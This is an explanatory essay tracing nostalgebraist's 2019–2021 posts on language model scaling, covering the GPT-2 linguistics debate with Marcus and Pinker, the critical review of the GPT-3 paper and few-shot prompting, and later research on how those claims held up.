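# nostalgebraist's posts on language model scaling, 2019–2022, and how their claims held up

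## 2019: GPT-2 as evidence about language

nostalgebraist is the pseudonym of a machine learning practitioner who blogs on Tumblr, and whose posts about language models reached a second audience on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI or worry about it. The author also ran a Tumblr bot, nostalgebraist-autoresponder, which its followers called Frank. Frank's first versions ran on GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI brought out in stages during 2019, with extra training on the author's own posts. The author swapped in better models as they appeared, ending with Meta's Llama 1.

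Four posts set out nostalgebraist's views on scaling, or making language models larger and training them on more text. "human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal" (December 2019) argued that people who study language should be learning from GPT-2. "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" (May 2020) reviewed OpenAI's report on a model about a hundred times larger. "larger language models may disappoint you" (November 2021) is an unfinished draft about what still larger models would and would not do. "chinchilla's wild implications" (July 2022) discussed a new result from the laboratory DeepMind and asked whether enough text existed to act on it.

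A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can write text by predicting one token after another. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is the number of parameters. The transformer is the neural network design behind the GPT models and most later language models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its amount of training data or its computing budget. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

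### Rules, networks and the past tense

The title of the 2019 essay plays on *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. In that paper, Marcus asked whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was nearing a limit. In the essay, nostalgebraist criticizes Marcus's 2019 views using arguments Marcus made in 2001, which came out of a dispute among psychologists about English verbs.

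In the 1980s some psychologists began using small neural networks to model human learning, an approach called connectionism. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland made the past tense its test case for whether the mind really has rules. Most English verbs take "-ed", and a child who says "I eated it" has applied that rule to an exception. According to the essay, the networks of the period tended to produce "ated" instead, a blend of the irregular form and the regular ending. Formal grammars described the correct forms well but did not explain how anyone learns them, which the connectionists hoped to do.

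Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) separated two questions that the dispute had treated as one: whether the brain manipulates symbols, and whether it works something like a neural network. Manipulating symbols here means applying a general rule to a variable, a slot that any member of a class can fill. One such rule forms the past tense by adding "-ed" to any verb. Speakers apply it even to verbs they have never met, as in "out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus argued that some networks manipulate symbols, sometimes without their designers noticing, though both camps tended to assume that none could. He surveyed 21 network models of the past tense and concluded that the closer a model came to a rule plus a memory for exceptions, the better it performed. On this view, researchers have to find out what a network computes and which features of its wiring make that possible, rather than check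 whether it looks symbolic.

Marcus also had a specific reason for thinking that plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, would fail. The author set it out for a LessWrong reader who asked. A unit in the first hidden layer computes

h = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant called the bias. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to a gradient, and the gradient for wᵢ contains xᵢ as a factor. If xᵢ is zero in every training example, wᵢ never moves from its starting value. If xᵢ is always some other constant, the network cannot distinguish its effect from that of the bias. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers and sees only even ones, which end in 0. It has no reason to do anything at the last position except output 0, and it will get every odd number wrong. A person who has grasped "copy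 the input" will not.

Later designs reduce the problem through weight sharing, which means applying the same weights at many positions so what the network learns at one position carries over to others. Convolutional networks for images, the recurrent text networks called LSTMs, and transformers all do this in some form. Nostalgebraist thought this history vindicated Marcus, because researchers had given their networks more structure and the networks had become far better at language.

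### The compositionality dilemma

By then Marcus was a leading critic of deep learning. The passage that provoked the essay comes from *Rebooting AI*, which he published with Ernest Davis in 2019. They wrote that deep learning lacks compositionality, the linguists' term for building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and phrases. A reader understands "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" by combining a number with a unit into a length, and the length with two heavenly bodies into a claim about distance. On their account, a deep learning system has only a mass of features without structure. One of their examples was Google Translate. In August 2018, it translated "works" in a sentence about an electrician who "works on Sundays" using the French verb for a machine that functions, apparently because it connected "works" with the nearby word "telephone". By March 2019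 the system got the sentence right, though Marcus and Davis found the fix fragile.

In October 2019, Steven Pinker, the Harvard psycholinguist who had trained Marcus, criticized a sample of GPT-2's prose. He said that the model does not retain how it began a sentence, so it will not reliably complete it with the right grammatical agreement. He also objected that real language is a mapping between meaning and words, not a monologue that sounds like English.

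GPT-2's sentences were almost always well formed, with verbs agreeing, irregular forms correct and clauses properly nested. After fine-tuning on a dozen of Vladimir Nabokov's books, it produced passages that nostalgebraist thought would be good coming from Nabokov. No program in 2001 came close. In the essay, nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 therefore has whatever fluent writing requires. Either it implements compositionality, even if nobody can see where, or fluent writing does not require compositionality, and a large part of what linguists regarded as essential to language can come about by other means. The author allowed that the model might fail tests that children pass, and called it a machine "which can write but not wug", after the test with invented words that psychologists give to children. Such a failure would also be a discovery, since it would show that some linguistic abilities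 can exist without others.

The argument is logically valid, so its strength depends on its premise and on how much one learns in either case. The premise was best supported for grammar. Pinker's complaint about agreement was wrong as a general description. Marcus himself granted in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in the online magazine The Gradient in 2020, that the model's sentences were almost always grammatical and, in small batches, often indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The literary evidence was weaker. Nostalgebraist has since described the early Frank as very incoherent and said that the resemblance was mainly in surface style.

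Pinker's other complaint is harder to dismiss, and nostalgebraist mostly answers it with indignation, asking whether the past tense no longer matters. A LessWrong commenter made a related point, arguing that GPT-2 did not know how many legs a dog has and so was not building meanings out of parts. Nostalgebraist conceded that compositionality, strictly defined, concerns meaning, and that a model trained only on words has no referents for them. But the criticism would then apply to any language model, and it would fail for a neural network that writes captions for pictures. Nostalgebraist had taken Marcus to mean that deep learning lacks structured representations, the nested phrases within phrases that most linguists think grammar itself requires. GPT-2's good grammar is relevant evidence against that claim.

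Other readers objected that fluent output shows nothing about how people produce language. One thought GPT-2 had only automated lower-level matters such as word choice, which linguists had long attributed to association, so they had little to learn from it. Nostalgebraist replied that this stretched the term "word choice" too far. Association may explain which noun fills a slot in a sentence, but orthodox linguists had never thought it could produce the sentence itself. Nostalgebraist also argued, on grounds of parsimony, that if one mechanism yields both syntax and style, theorists should hesitate before positing two. Another commenter pointed to Corey Washington, who studied linguistics at MIT in the 1980s and admitted that he would have bet heavily against GPT-2's method. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits the orthodoxy nostalgebraist described.

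GPT-2's fluent output does not establish what process produced it. Nostalgebraist agreed with a reader that such systems need far more data than people do. The fluency of a model trained on 8 million web pages might show only that enough text can substitute for whatever children use to learn language. That would still be worth knowing, but it is a weaker conclusion than the essay's tone suggests.

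### What the author withdrew

About a year later, the author reviewed the essay on LessWrong and sorted its claims into three groups. Some still seemed true and neglected to the author: GPT-2 had linguistic abilities previously seen only in humans, scholars had written a great deal about what computation such abilities would require, and some of the main participants in those debates were not revisiting them now that a working example existed.

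After two OpenAI papers from 2020, nostalgebraist no longer found it plausible that the transformer is specially suited to language. One paper made it seem more likely that the older LSTMs would behave like GPT-2 if given much more data and computing power. The other showed transformers working in much the same way on images, video and mathematics. The transformer now looked like a good default design for the computing power of the time. This moved nostalgebraist closer to a forecast he had rejected, in which a LessWrong reader gave an 80% chance that researchers would match the best language models within three years without transformers. He had also come to think that Marcus would keep his view of GPT-2-like systems whatever they achieved.

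The review called a third group of the essay's claims misleading. The essay had overstated how closely later systems resembled what Marcus wanted in 2001, which was designs that encode human knowledge about language from the start. LSTMs and transformers have more structure than a plain network, but engineers didn't add that structure to enforce the regularities of grammar. Nostalgebraist had known this when writing the essay, and suggested that the irony of Marcus rejecting his own success had been too appealing to give up.

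The dilemma still holds after these corrections because it depends on what GPT-2 does, not on why the design works. But the corrections remove most of the support for the essay's suggestion that the transformer's wiring might resemble the brain's.

### Can the models wug yet?

A wug test asks whether a speaker can apply grammatical rules to an invented word, such as by forming the plural "wugs" from "wug". nostalgebraist had tried it on GPT-2, with equivocal results. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (Weissweiler et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT systematically in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. ChatGPT did worse than humans and about as well as some older systems built for the task. GPT-3 had done well at a different task, using a made-up word in a sentence. Language models' writing had improved greatly since GPT-2, but their ability to inflect invented words still lagged behind it.

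*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) helps explain the gap by comparing people and models on the plurals of 30 invented words in several languages. A model's accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is. The natural explanation is that larger communities produce more training text. If so, the models' errors come more from having seen too little of a language than from the difficulty of its rules.

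*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested whether a language model forms words by rule or by analogy. English turns adjectives into nouns in more than one way ("sad" gives "sadness", "rapid" gives "rapidity"), and speakers must decide which ending suits a new adjective. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two kinds of cognitive model to the language model's training data, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy with similar known words. They compared the predictions of each with the language model's choices and concluded that analogy plays a bigger part than researchers had thought. This counts against the idea that fluent output rests on Marcus's rules over variables, at least for word formation.

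*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) extends the old past-tense dispute to Spanish verbs such as "poner", whose stem changes in "pongo" and "ponga". It compared transformers with 107 native speakers, who saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and produced a third. The transformers learned the pattern for real verbs, including verbs absent from training, but none treated the invented verbs as the speakers did. These networks learned from tables of verb forms rather than large amounts of text, so the result is more relevant to the transformer as a design than to the largest commercial models.

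For those, the recent evidence is informal. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), reports that GPT-5 is as good as adults at producing grammatical but meaningless sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, retried a puzzle that earlier critics had used against the models, in which the model must judge whether a string made up only of the invented word "glart", used as both noun and verb, is grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that the answer might change if the invented verb arranged its subject and object differently from English "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not generally recommend judging models by single prompts, and they doubt that many people would pass this one.

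### The research the essay asked for

Linguists did take up the question, some of them before the essay appeared. Futrell and Mahowald trace a line of experiments back to 2018 on how networks handle questions and relative clauses, where a word can appear far from the place in the sentence it belongs. The essay's complaint was fair to Pinker's public comments, but less fair to the field and not quite fair to Marcus. His 2020 article did treat GPT-2 as evidence about the mind, using it to test John Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate. He judged that the idea had so far failed, because GPT-2 could not follow simple events. When a prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, its output gave the total as 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on his pilot benchmark.

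The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald made the most prominent case for learning from the models in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They rejected both the view that language models teach us nothing about language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. The 25 commentaries gathered by the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* show how divided the field remains. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis and colleagues called the models useless for linguistics because they need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas children develop language from very little. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as a child who learns from sound can represent more than sound. Marcus made a similar argument in 2001.

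One of their examples shows how to test such a claim. To turn "The newt that can sing will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the verb of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and these learned the rule based on structure. Other researchers have altered representations inside language models and watched the output change. Those experiments are better evidence than fluent prose that the models use hierarchical structure. The evidence on syntax therefore favours the possibility that Marcus and Davis denied, that deep learning implements something like the structure linguists describe, though the results on word formation point more towards analogy.

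Theorists now argue over which side should take credit. McCoy argues in *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) that language models are compatible with generative linguistics, Noam Chomsky's tradition, in which formal rules generate the sentences of a language. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the models may have learned such rules, which they would count as a striking victory for generativists, but they consider this unproven. They think the models have already vindicated the rival tradition, which explains language through patterns of use, because its critics had long said that such methods could never build complex sentences. The essay's two possibilities have in effect become competing research programmes. Slides by Futrell (2026), hosted by a generative linguistics society, use GPT-2 as an example. The model gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the same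 words in reverse about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order is about eight times as likely even though the sentence makes no sense.

Marcus's objection has shifted. In 2020 he wrote that a long, coherent conversation with GPT-2 had probably been doctored; Futrell and Mahowald can now treat such conversations with current models as ordinary. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, from May 2022, Marcus still complained of unreliable reasoning, but his main point was that a theory of language should explain why human languages have the form they do, and that a system that learns any pattern equally well cannot. He quoted Chomsky's claim that GPT-3 would do as well or better on impossible languages, meaning invented ones that break the constraints shared by all human languages.

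Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested that claim in 2024 by training models on altered versions of English. Every impossible version was harder to learn than real English. The models therefore have some bias towards the way human languages work, although they can learn other things too. This result counts against Chomsky's prediction. Marcus's demand for an explanation still stands, because the result doesn't establish what the bias is or whether children share it.

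Nostalgebraist had also wanted to know whether the transformer resembles any circuit in the brain, and had searched the neurobiology literature without much success. Neuroscientists have since made language models a standard tool. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis, cites work from 2019 onwards that uses a model's internal representations of text to reconstruct patterns in brain scans, and *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) calls the models central tools where neuroscience and linguistics meet. A statistical match of this kind does not show that the model and the brain share a mechanism. Resnik, one of the 25 commentators, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists would be foolish not to study the aliens, and that even the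 differences would be informative. They also cite Ryu and Lewis (2025), who found that details of the transformer were closer than expected to existing models of working memory in sentence processing.

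## 2020: The review of the GPT-3 paper

Five months after the essay on GPT-2, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks.

At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged. In what they called few-shot learning, they put solved examples of a task in the model's input, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. They usually used between 10 and 100 solved examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once. For comparison, they also tested it with one example, and with no examples, only an instruction.

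nostalgebraist (2020) illustrated the method with capital cities. The older approach gives the model the question "What is the capital of France?" and a blank for the answer. The few-shot prompt gives that question with the answer "Paris", does the same for Spain and Lithuania, and then asks about Brazil. The model has to supply the last answer.

This illustration comes from "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which nostalgebraist wrote straight after the paper's release. "Disappointing" describes the paper, not the model. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) compared OpenAI to people who discover a superintelligent alien and report only that it has an IQ of about 100 when it is blackout drunk and in the middle of eight games of chess.

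### The case against the paper

GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought the name implied a bigger advance. GPT-2 had shown how much transformers improve with size, which few people knew at the time. By 2020 other groups had built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and nostalgebraist thought any of them deserved the name GPT-3 as much as OpenAI's model did.

Learning from a handful of examples, as people do, might have been new, and it would have answered one of Gary Marcus's concerns about neural networks. But the paper had dozens of graphs of performance against model size and, on a first reading, nostalgebraist found only one of performance against K, the number of examples given to the model. That graph showed results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. Nostalgebraist saw an improvement from zero examples to one and then "a pretty flat line".

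Brown and colleagues describe the same graph as showing a steady rise. They calculate that going from one example to eight improved GPT-3's score about as much as 500,000 additional training examples improved BERT-Large, a fine-tuned transformer about 500 times smaller. So the line does rise, though slowly after the first example. Nostalgebraist had also missed a second graph, which they later called more impressive. It shows GPT-3's score on removing stray symbols from a word, which was 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

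In the review, nostalgebraist complained that the paper treated benchmarks as the goal. To nostalgebraist, GPT-2 mattered for its general command of language, and its passable scores on specialised tests were only a playful way of showing that off. GPT-3's scores were not outstanding anyway. With 32 examples per task, it averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, against 69.0 for BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it did no better than chance. In a later comment, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-style model needs about a hundred times as many parameters as a BERT-style model to match it on such tests.

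The experiment that most interested nostalgebraist, a relative of the wug test, received little attention in the paper. Brown and colleagues defined an invented word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. When told that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a girl who got excited while playing tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Nostalgebraist counted six successes in six tries and asked why nobody had run a larger sample, when Brown and colleagues had done so for about 40 duller tasks. A person had written the first of the six answers as an example, so the true count was five out of five. This slightly strengthens the complaint, since five sentences are very little evidence.

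### What fifty sums could teach

Brown and colleagues included arithmetic to test whether GPT-3 could reason on the spot. Each test had 2,000 random problems. With solved examples in its input, GPT-3 got all of the two-digit additions right, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about 25% of the four-digit ones. It was probably not repeating memorized answers, because the researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and GPT-3 often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

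Nostalgebraist accepted for the sake of argument that GPT-3 was calculating, and saw two ways it could be doing so. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. In that case the examples in the prompt should hardly matter, because the model would have learned only the usual meaning of "+". Or it might have a general ability to work out rules from examples, including those of addition. Then the examples would matter a great deal, because they would specify one of a vast number of possible formal systems. Such a model could also learn an invented arithmetic in which "+" means something else. Nostalgebraist called this possibility "wild" because it would amount to a general reasoning ability in a program trained on language.

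Nostalgebraist's best guess was that OpenAI meant something milder, that training teaches the model to add and the examples tell it that addition is the task. But the prompt contained 50 solved problems, and nobody who can add needs that many to recognise addition. By the fiftieth, the only alternatives left to rule out are perverse ones, such as addition in which 52 means 37.

Another reader was sure that GPT-3 was reasoning in a general way, so nostalgebraist described the test results that would show it. GPT-3 should score far above chance on invented arithmetics, and not much worse than on real arithmetic. Its scores should also depend more on how simple the invented rules are than on how closely they resemble the real ones. The LessWrong user dxu pointed out that many people would fail such a test, which is why IQ tests include similar puzzles.

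GPT-3's results do not fit the first explanation neatly. On four-digit addition it scored 4% with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with the full set. One example should have been enough to identify the task, so the later gain must have another cause. The 2021 draft by nostalgebraist suggests one. A language model continues a text as its writer probably would, including any likely mistakes. A long run of correct sums is evidence of a careful writer, which makes another correct sum more likely. The examples could then raise the score without teaching the model any arithmetic.

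### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that OpenAI had now confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that scaling up the same design would produce more impressive and more general abilities. Nostalgebraist agreed that the GPT-3 paper confirmed a familiar but untested prediction, and for that reason did not find it surprising. Another commenter in the thread said the result had raised their confidence that language models would keep scaling from 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years from about 20% to 30%.

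Kokotajlo made the stronger case in this exchange. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and a trend can fail to hold across a gap that wide. Specialists were impressed too, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

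The pseudonymous writer gwern, a prominent advocate of scaling, thought nostalgebraist's complaints were minor. As gwern saw it, they were that the paper plotted too few values of K and neglected the handful of tasks nostalgebraist happened to like. Nostalgebraist asked what gwern considered the paper's main significance. gwern thought this was obvious from the scaling curves and the few-shot results, and that nostalgebraist was feigning ignorance. Nostalgebraist denied this and ended the conversation.

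Toward the end of the review, nostalgebraist gave a practical reason for doubting few-shot prompting. In ordinary machine learning work, spending a few days preparing a dataset for the exact problem had worked better than anything else nostalgebraist had tried. With prompting, people spend that time looking for a good prompt instead, and they usually get worse results from a far more expensive model.

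The longest exchange was with dxu, who suspected hindsight and asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted in advance. Nostalgebraist answered that bigger models would obviously do better, but that fine-tuning would still win by a large margin on most tasks. The paper's appendix seemed to support this, since few-shot performance on many tasks had levelled off by 175 billion parameters or was too erratic to show a trend.

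dxu read the same graphs as evidence of sudden jumps. On several tasks, including some in SuperGLUE, small models made almost no progress and the largest one improved sharply, so a flat curve might mean only that the model was still too small. The author looked again and saw noise, of the kind that appears when each point on a graph rests on too little data.

Noise may explain some of the SuperGLUE curves, but it cannot explain the arithmetic results, because each score rests on 2,000 problems. Brown and colleagues found that their 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only half the time and scored less than 10% on everything harder. Noise is also unlikely to explain the results on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The smaller models stayed at chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system, with an estimated standard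 deviation of 1.2 points. Nostalgebraist accepted that arithmetic ability appeared only at very large scale, and in 2021 returned to the general question of jumps in performance.

A poor prompt could also produce a flat curve. Nostalgebraist had listed WiC among the tasks where GPT-3 would probably never catch up with fine-tuning. A reader then reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

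In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), gwern wrote that the GPT-3 paper came out to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the title of nostalgebraist's review summed up the consensus. Half a year later, by gwern's account, samples of GPT-3's writing had been impressing people for months, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were claiming to have expected it all along. This may be true of machine learning researchers in general, but LessWrong reacted differently. Kokotajlo's comment was the most upvoted reply there when dxu wrote, and the review attracted many downvotes. Nostalgebraist had written the review expecting people to be too excited about the paper.

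### What the examples do

In the review, nostalgebraist had asked what a model gains from its fiftieth example. janus, a pseudonymous researcher who was much more enthusiastic about GPT-3, ran experiments on this with French-to-English translation. Some of the results appeared in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which compared several prompts. One was the GPT-3 paper's own format. Another was little more than the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. A third described a "masterful French translator" who was about to translate the phrase. The scores below measure how much the 13-billion-parameter model's output overlapped with a human translation.

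| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the second prompt, ten examples did not improve the results, and one example made them worse. GPT-3 sometimes treated a single example as the start of a story and carried its content into the next translation. janus also examined the failures of the original prompt without examples, and found that GPT-3 had often produced a blank line or another French sentence instead of attempting a translation. On this evidence, GPT-3 could already translate well, and the examples mostly made it clear that the task was translation.

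The experiment covered only one language pair, and OpenAI's figure for a model of this size, 38.3 with 64 examples, was higher than any in the table. The examples may therefore have had some further effect. But the result supports nostalgebraist's suspicion about the GPT-3 paper's term "meta-learning". Brown and colleagues had defined it in a footnote to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a familiar one. Nostalgebraist thought that casual readers would take it to mean only the first.

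Commenting on nostalgebraist's 2021 draft, janus described a similar result for sorting lists of five whole numbers. GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like Python documentation. The Python prompt contained no information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability and failed to use it with the other prompts. Nostalgebraist suspected that this ability was a blend of many partly memorized programming tutorials, not a sorting procedure.

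The effect seems to have been that large only in the early model. Another user repeated the test on a later OpenAI model, davinci-002, which sorted five numbers easily with any prompt. On lists of ten, it scored about 60% with either the plain request or the Python version, but about 25% with 32 examples. A newer open model, Mixtral 8x7B, showed no meaningful difference between prompts.

Other researchers found the same thing using different methods. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in classification prompts with random ones, and performance barely fell. The examples still helped by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the same examples could take a model from close to the best known result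 to random guessing. The order adds no information about the task, so a learner working only from the examples' content should not be so sensitive to it. The problem persisted after GPT-3, and *Optimizing Example Ordering for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that order affected performance across several models and datasets.

None of this rules out real learning from a prompt. janus thought that GPT-3 could learn this way and that describing it as learning was misleading mainly for tasks such as translation. Brown and colleagues' word puzzles were better evidence of learning, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. When a word's letters had been cycled round, GPT-3 restored it 4% of the time with only an instruction, 22% with one example and 38% with a hundred. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or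 thousands of examples, and its performance kept improving on many tasks. It could even learn to go against associations from its training, such as when the researchers rotated the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive" on sentences from financial news, which recognising a familiar task cannot explain. The review was right about what GPT-3's examples mostly did in translation, but later models learned more from a prompt than nostalgebraist had expected.

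### Invented arithmetic

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues came close to running the test nostalgebraist had asked for in the review. They gave GPT-4 and other models two-digit additions in unusual number bases. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, and 5 + 5 makes 11. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in several other bases, although still well above chance. Showing it solved examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

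The result is mixed by the author's three criteria. The models did better than guessing but much worse than on ordinary base-10 arithmetic, even though base 9 is no more complicated. Familiarity therefore mattered more than simplicity, which favours the explanation that the models had mainly learned the arithmetic in their training text, though they were not limited to it. The test is also easier than the one nostalgebraist proposed, because other bases appear in textbooks and Wu and colleagues told the models which base to use. With an invented operation, the models would have to work out the rule from examples alone.

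A LessWrong discussion of *who models the models that model models* contains a looser parallel. One commenter was surprised that a language model could sort iris flowers into species from rows of bare numbers, and noted that larger models seemed to do it better. This looks like finding a rule from examples, but the iris measurements are among the most widely copied datasets in statistics, so the model may have relied partly on memory.

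Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023, which were not reasoning models. A reasoning model can convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the answer back, as many people would. The result from Wu and colleagues is therefore good evidence about what language models pick up from text, but weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do.

### The 2021 review and the bet on fine-tuning

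In December 2021, nostalgebraist looked back on the post for LessWrong and still endorsed most of it. Nostalgebraist thought the term "meta-learning" had caused a great deal of confusion. Most of the paper, in nostalgebraist's view, showed that GPT-3 could do what BERT already did, which was an underwhelming result for a model of that size and, if anything, an argument against prompting.

Nostalgebraist withdrew the complaint about the name and the claim that the GPT-3 paper was just about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. The paper had made a larger jump in scale than earlier work, and nostalgebraist thought the result was worth knowing even if it was "nothing especially novel". In the review, nostalgebraist had also treated it as settled that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones. Nostalgebraist still believed this, but admitted having been more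 confident than the evidence allowed.

The most important admission was that nostalgebraist had misread OpenAI's intentions, assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that the paper used it only to show what the model knew. OpenAI then opened GPT-3 to outside users through a paid service, where they controlled the model by writing prompts. *Making GPT-3 Generate 3 of a Kind* (2021) dates the announcement to June 2020, within weeks of the review. The service "blindsided" nostalgebraist, who now saw that OpenAI had been serious about prompting since GPT-2.

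The review's clearest forecast was about whether few-shot learning had promise as a tool for people. Asked this, nostalgebraist answered, "no, I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred," meaning fine-tuning by users on a dataset made for their problem. This was wrong about what most users would do. People now type a request and get an answer, and few ever prepare a dataset. Prompting also caught up on quality in at least one area where specialised systems had been strong. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model given five good example translations could beat the best English–Chinese system from a 2021 news translation competition.

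But the models people prompt differ from the GPT-3 of the paper. In 2021, janus noted that the original models reacted chaotically to most one-line requests, while OpenAI's "instruct" models reliably tried to carry them out. OpenAI had made the instruct models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people's requests and good responses. ChatGPT came from the same line of work, and in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, gwern called it "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient web interface. Fine-tuning turned out to be essential, but the developer does it once, for requests in general, so users don't have to. It also largely replaces the examples in GPT-3's prompts, which janus found served to tell the model what the user wants.

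## 2021: What larger models would and would not do

By 2021 the argument was about GPT-3's successors. After abandoning several attempts to set out a position, nostalgebraist wrote "larger language models may disappoint you" in July and published it unfinished on 26 November, with notes marking claims that had not held up.

Nostalgebraist expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". Nostalgebraist disagreed both with the many people on LessWrong who worried that a GPT-like model might become the first superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine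 able to do most of the intellectual work people do) and with those who were unimpressed by a sudden leap in what machines could do with language.

### The four-step case for scaling

Nostalgebraist attributed this argument to gwern and other enthusiasts:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could keep falling until it reaches the intrinsic entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains once every pattern has been accounted for.
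3. A model that had mastered every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry as well as possible, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

The author accepted the first three steps and doubted the fourth. Even if enough scaling would produce AGI, a noticeable gain in intelligence might take ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. The abilities people care about might also lie in the last small part of the loss above the entropy of text, where the difference between two models is too small to measure.

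The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Before GPT-3, gwern had found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, because many methods solve AI in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed gwern's mind. gwern estimated that its loss was about 50% below GPT-2's and asked what another 30% would bring.

Nostalgebraist planned but never wrote two sections questioning whether GPT-3 was smarter. According to the notes, one would have argued that standard tests were too easy to reveal further growth. The other would have argued that people are amazed by the first GPT model they encounter and credit its size, although the smaller model before it could do most of the same things. Both arguments are reasons to distrust the evidence for the fourth step, but they are not evidence that the step is false.

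### Ecological evaluation

Nostalgebraist proposed "ecological evaluation", which means testing a model in a setup where training rewards it for using the ability in question. Similarly, an experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. A prompt gives a language model no comparable incentive, because pretraining rewarded it for guessing how a text continues, whether or not the continuation is correct. To provide one, researchers can fine-tune the model on the task, or build it into an agent that learns from rewards and needs to understand text to earn them.

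On this view, prompting underestimates what models can do, because a model may be able to do a task but fail to recognise that the prompt calls for it. Prompting also overestimates how much ability grows with size, because larger models are better at recognising the task. Suppose a small model recognises a task half the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases, for a score of 40%. A larger model that recognises the task 95% of the time and succeeds in 84% of those cases scores about 80%, twice as high, even though its underlying ability is barely greater.

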